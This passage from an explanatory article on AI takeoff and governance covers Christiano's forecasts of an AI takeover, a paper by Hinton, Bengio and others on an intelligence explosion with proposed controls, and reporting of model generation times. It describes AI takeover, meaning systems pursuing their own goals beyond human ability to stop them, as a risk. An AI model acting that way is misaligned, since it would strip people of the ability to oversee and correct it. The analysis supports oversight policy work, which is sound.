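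To illustrate the difference with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If a country got 5 instead of 3 for racing alone, each should race however much it trusted the other. Inspections can therefore prevent a race in the first case but not, on their own, in the second. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it. But a government confident of controlling its own system would see the payoffs differently.

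A continuous takeoff leaves time to negotiate and inspect only if it lasts long enough. Christiano thinks fixing the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. That would be a minor delay in a twenty-year takeoff, but a one-year takeoff might be over before the security was fixed.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's forecasts show that someone can expect a continuous takeoff and still worry about it. After years as the main defender of the gradual view, he wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

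Christiano went further in November at the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

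A week later, he gave figures for the coming year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. The two forecasts are consistent, since a 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

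These numbers are one expert's judgment, and he presented no calculation for them. But they don't depend on a sudden jump. Even in 2018, Christiano thought a continuous takeoff could plausibly be over in as little as about a year after AI took charge of its own development. In 2026, he worries that people will lose control at some point while AI is improving and have to give up a great deal to stop. They may not notice when things begin to go wrong, because the companies' ways of assessing risk are immature. If they do notice and hold back a powerful system, someone may steal it.

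Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, before the takeoff, until they can protect what they discover. He admits that few people share this view. The proposal is weakened by the fact that a pause also gives less careful developers time to catch up. He answers that they can already catch up by theft, and that a company which improves its algorithms today may be improving its rivals' algorithms too.

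### What the AI pioneers asked for

On 28 September 2026, the Turing Award winners Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with co-authors including Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

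The paper's most quoted scenario is that a year's worth of today's progress could take about five weeks. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI takes over all of the research and the returns to research (r) stay near the published estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. This acceleration would be continuous, and it depends on the higher estimates of r. At the 0.83 found for computer chess, progress would slow down after the initial boost from automation.

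According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the paper says that an explosion is far from certain and that a shortage of chips, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. The paper calls for governments to act beforehand because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. It also warns that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke a conflict between countries.

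Their requests to governments fall under three headings:

- **Visibility.** Auditors would work inside the leading companies. The companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.
- **Control.** Governments would set safety requirements and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and would be able to shut down dangerous experiments. AI research would take place on secure, isolated networks. Countries would share information about incidents and develop ways to verify an agreement to slow down.
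- **Preparation.** Governments would plan for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI. Citizens and public bodies would get the means to detect and challenge unlawful uses of it.

The verification tools matter most if Katzke and Futerman are right about the trust dilemma, because each country would need evidence that the other was holding back. A speed limit would be harder to design. The Epoch index was rising by a little over one point a month before the latest records, and a routine recalculation can move a model's score by a few points, so a monthly limit based on the index would mostly be responding to noise.

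### Reporting the length of each generation

Governments would start with very little information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies to learn how far AI has automated AI research. Some recent laws require companies to disclose more about their most advanced models, but they don't focus on this automation.

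Ord's proposal would make companies report their generation times, which can't be worked out from test scores. Suppose one company releases a model every four months that is twice as capable as the last, while another releases one every month that is 19% better than the last. Both have a doubling time of four months. But if each found a way to double the gain from every generation, the second company would benefit within a month, while the first might have to wait four months.

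Governments could also use generation times to work out how quickly they had to react. Ord lists a speed limit and a mandatory pause among the possible restrictions, and either has to take effect before the next model is finished. Governments couldn't tell from the figures whether an explosion was coming, but they could see that the existing checks had become too slow. For example, METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. If a generation took a month, Anthropic would have replaced its models at least twice before the evaluators left.
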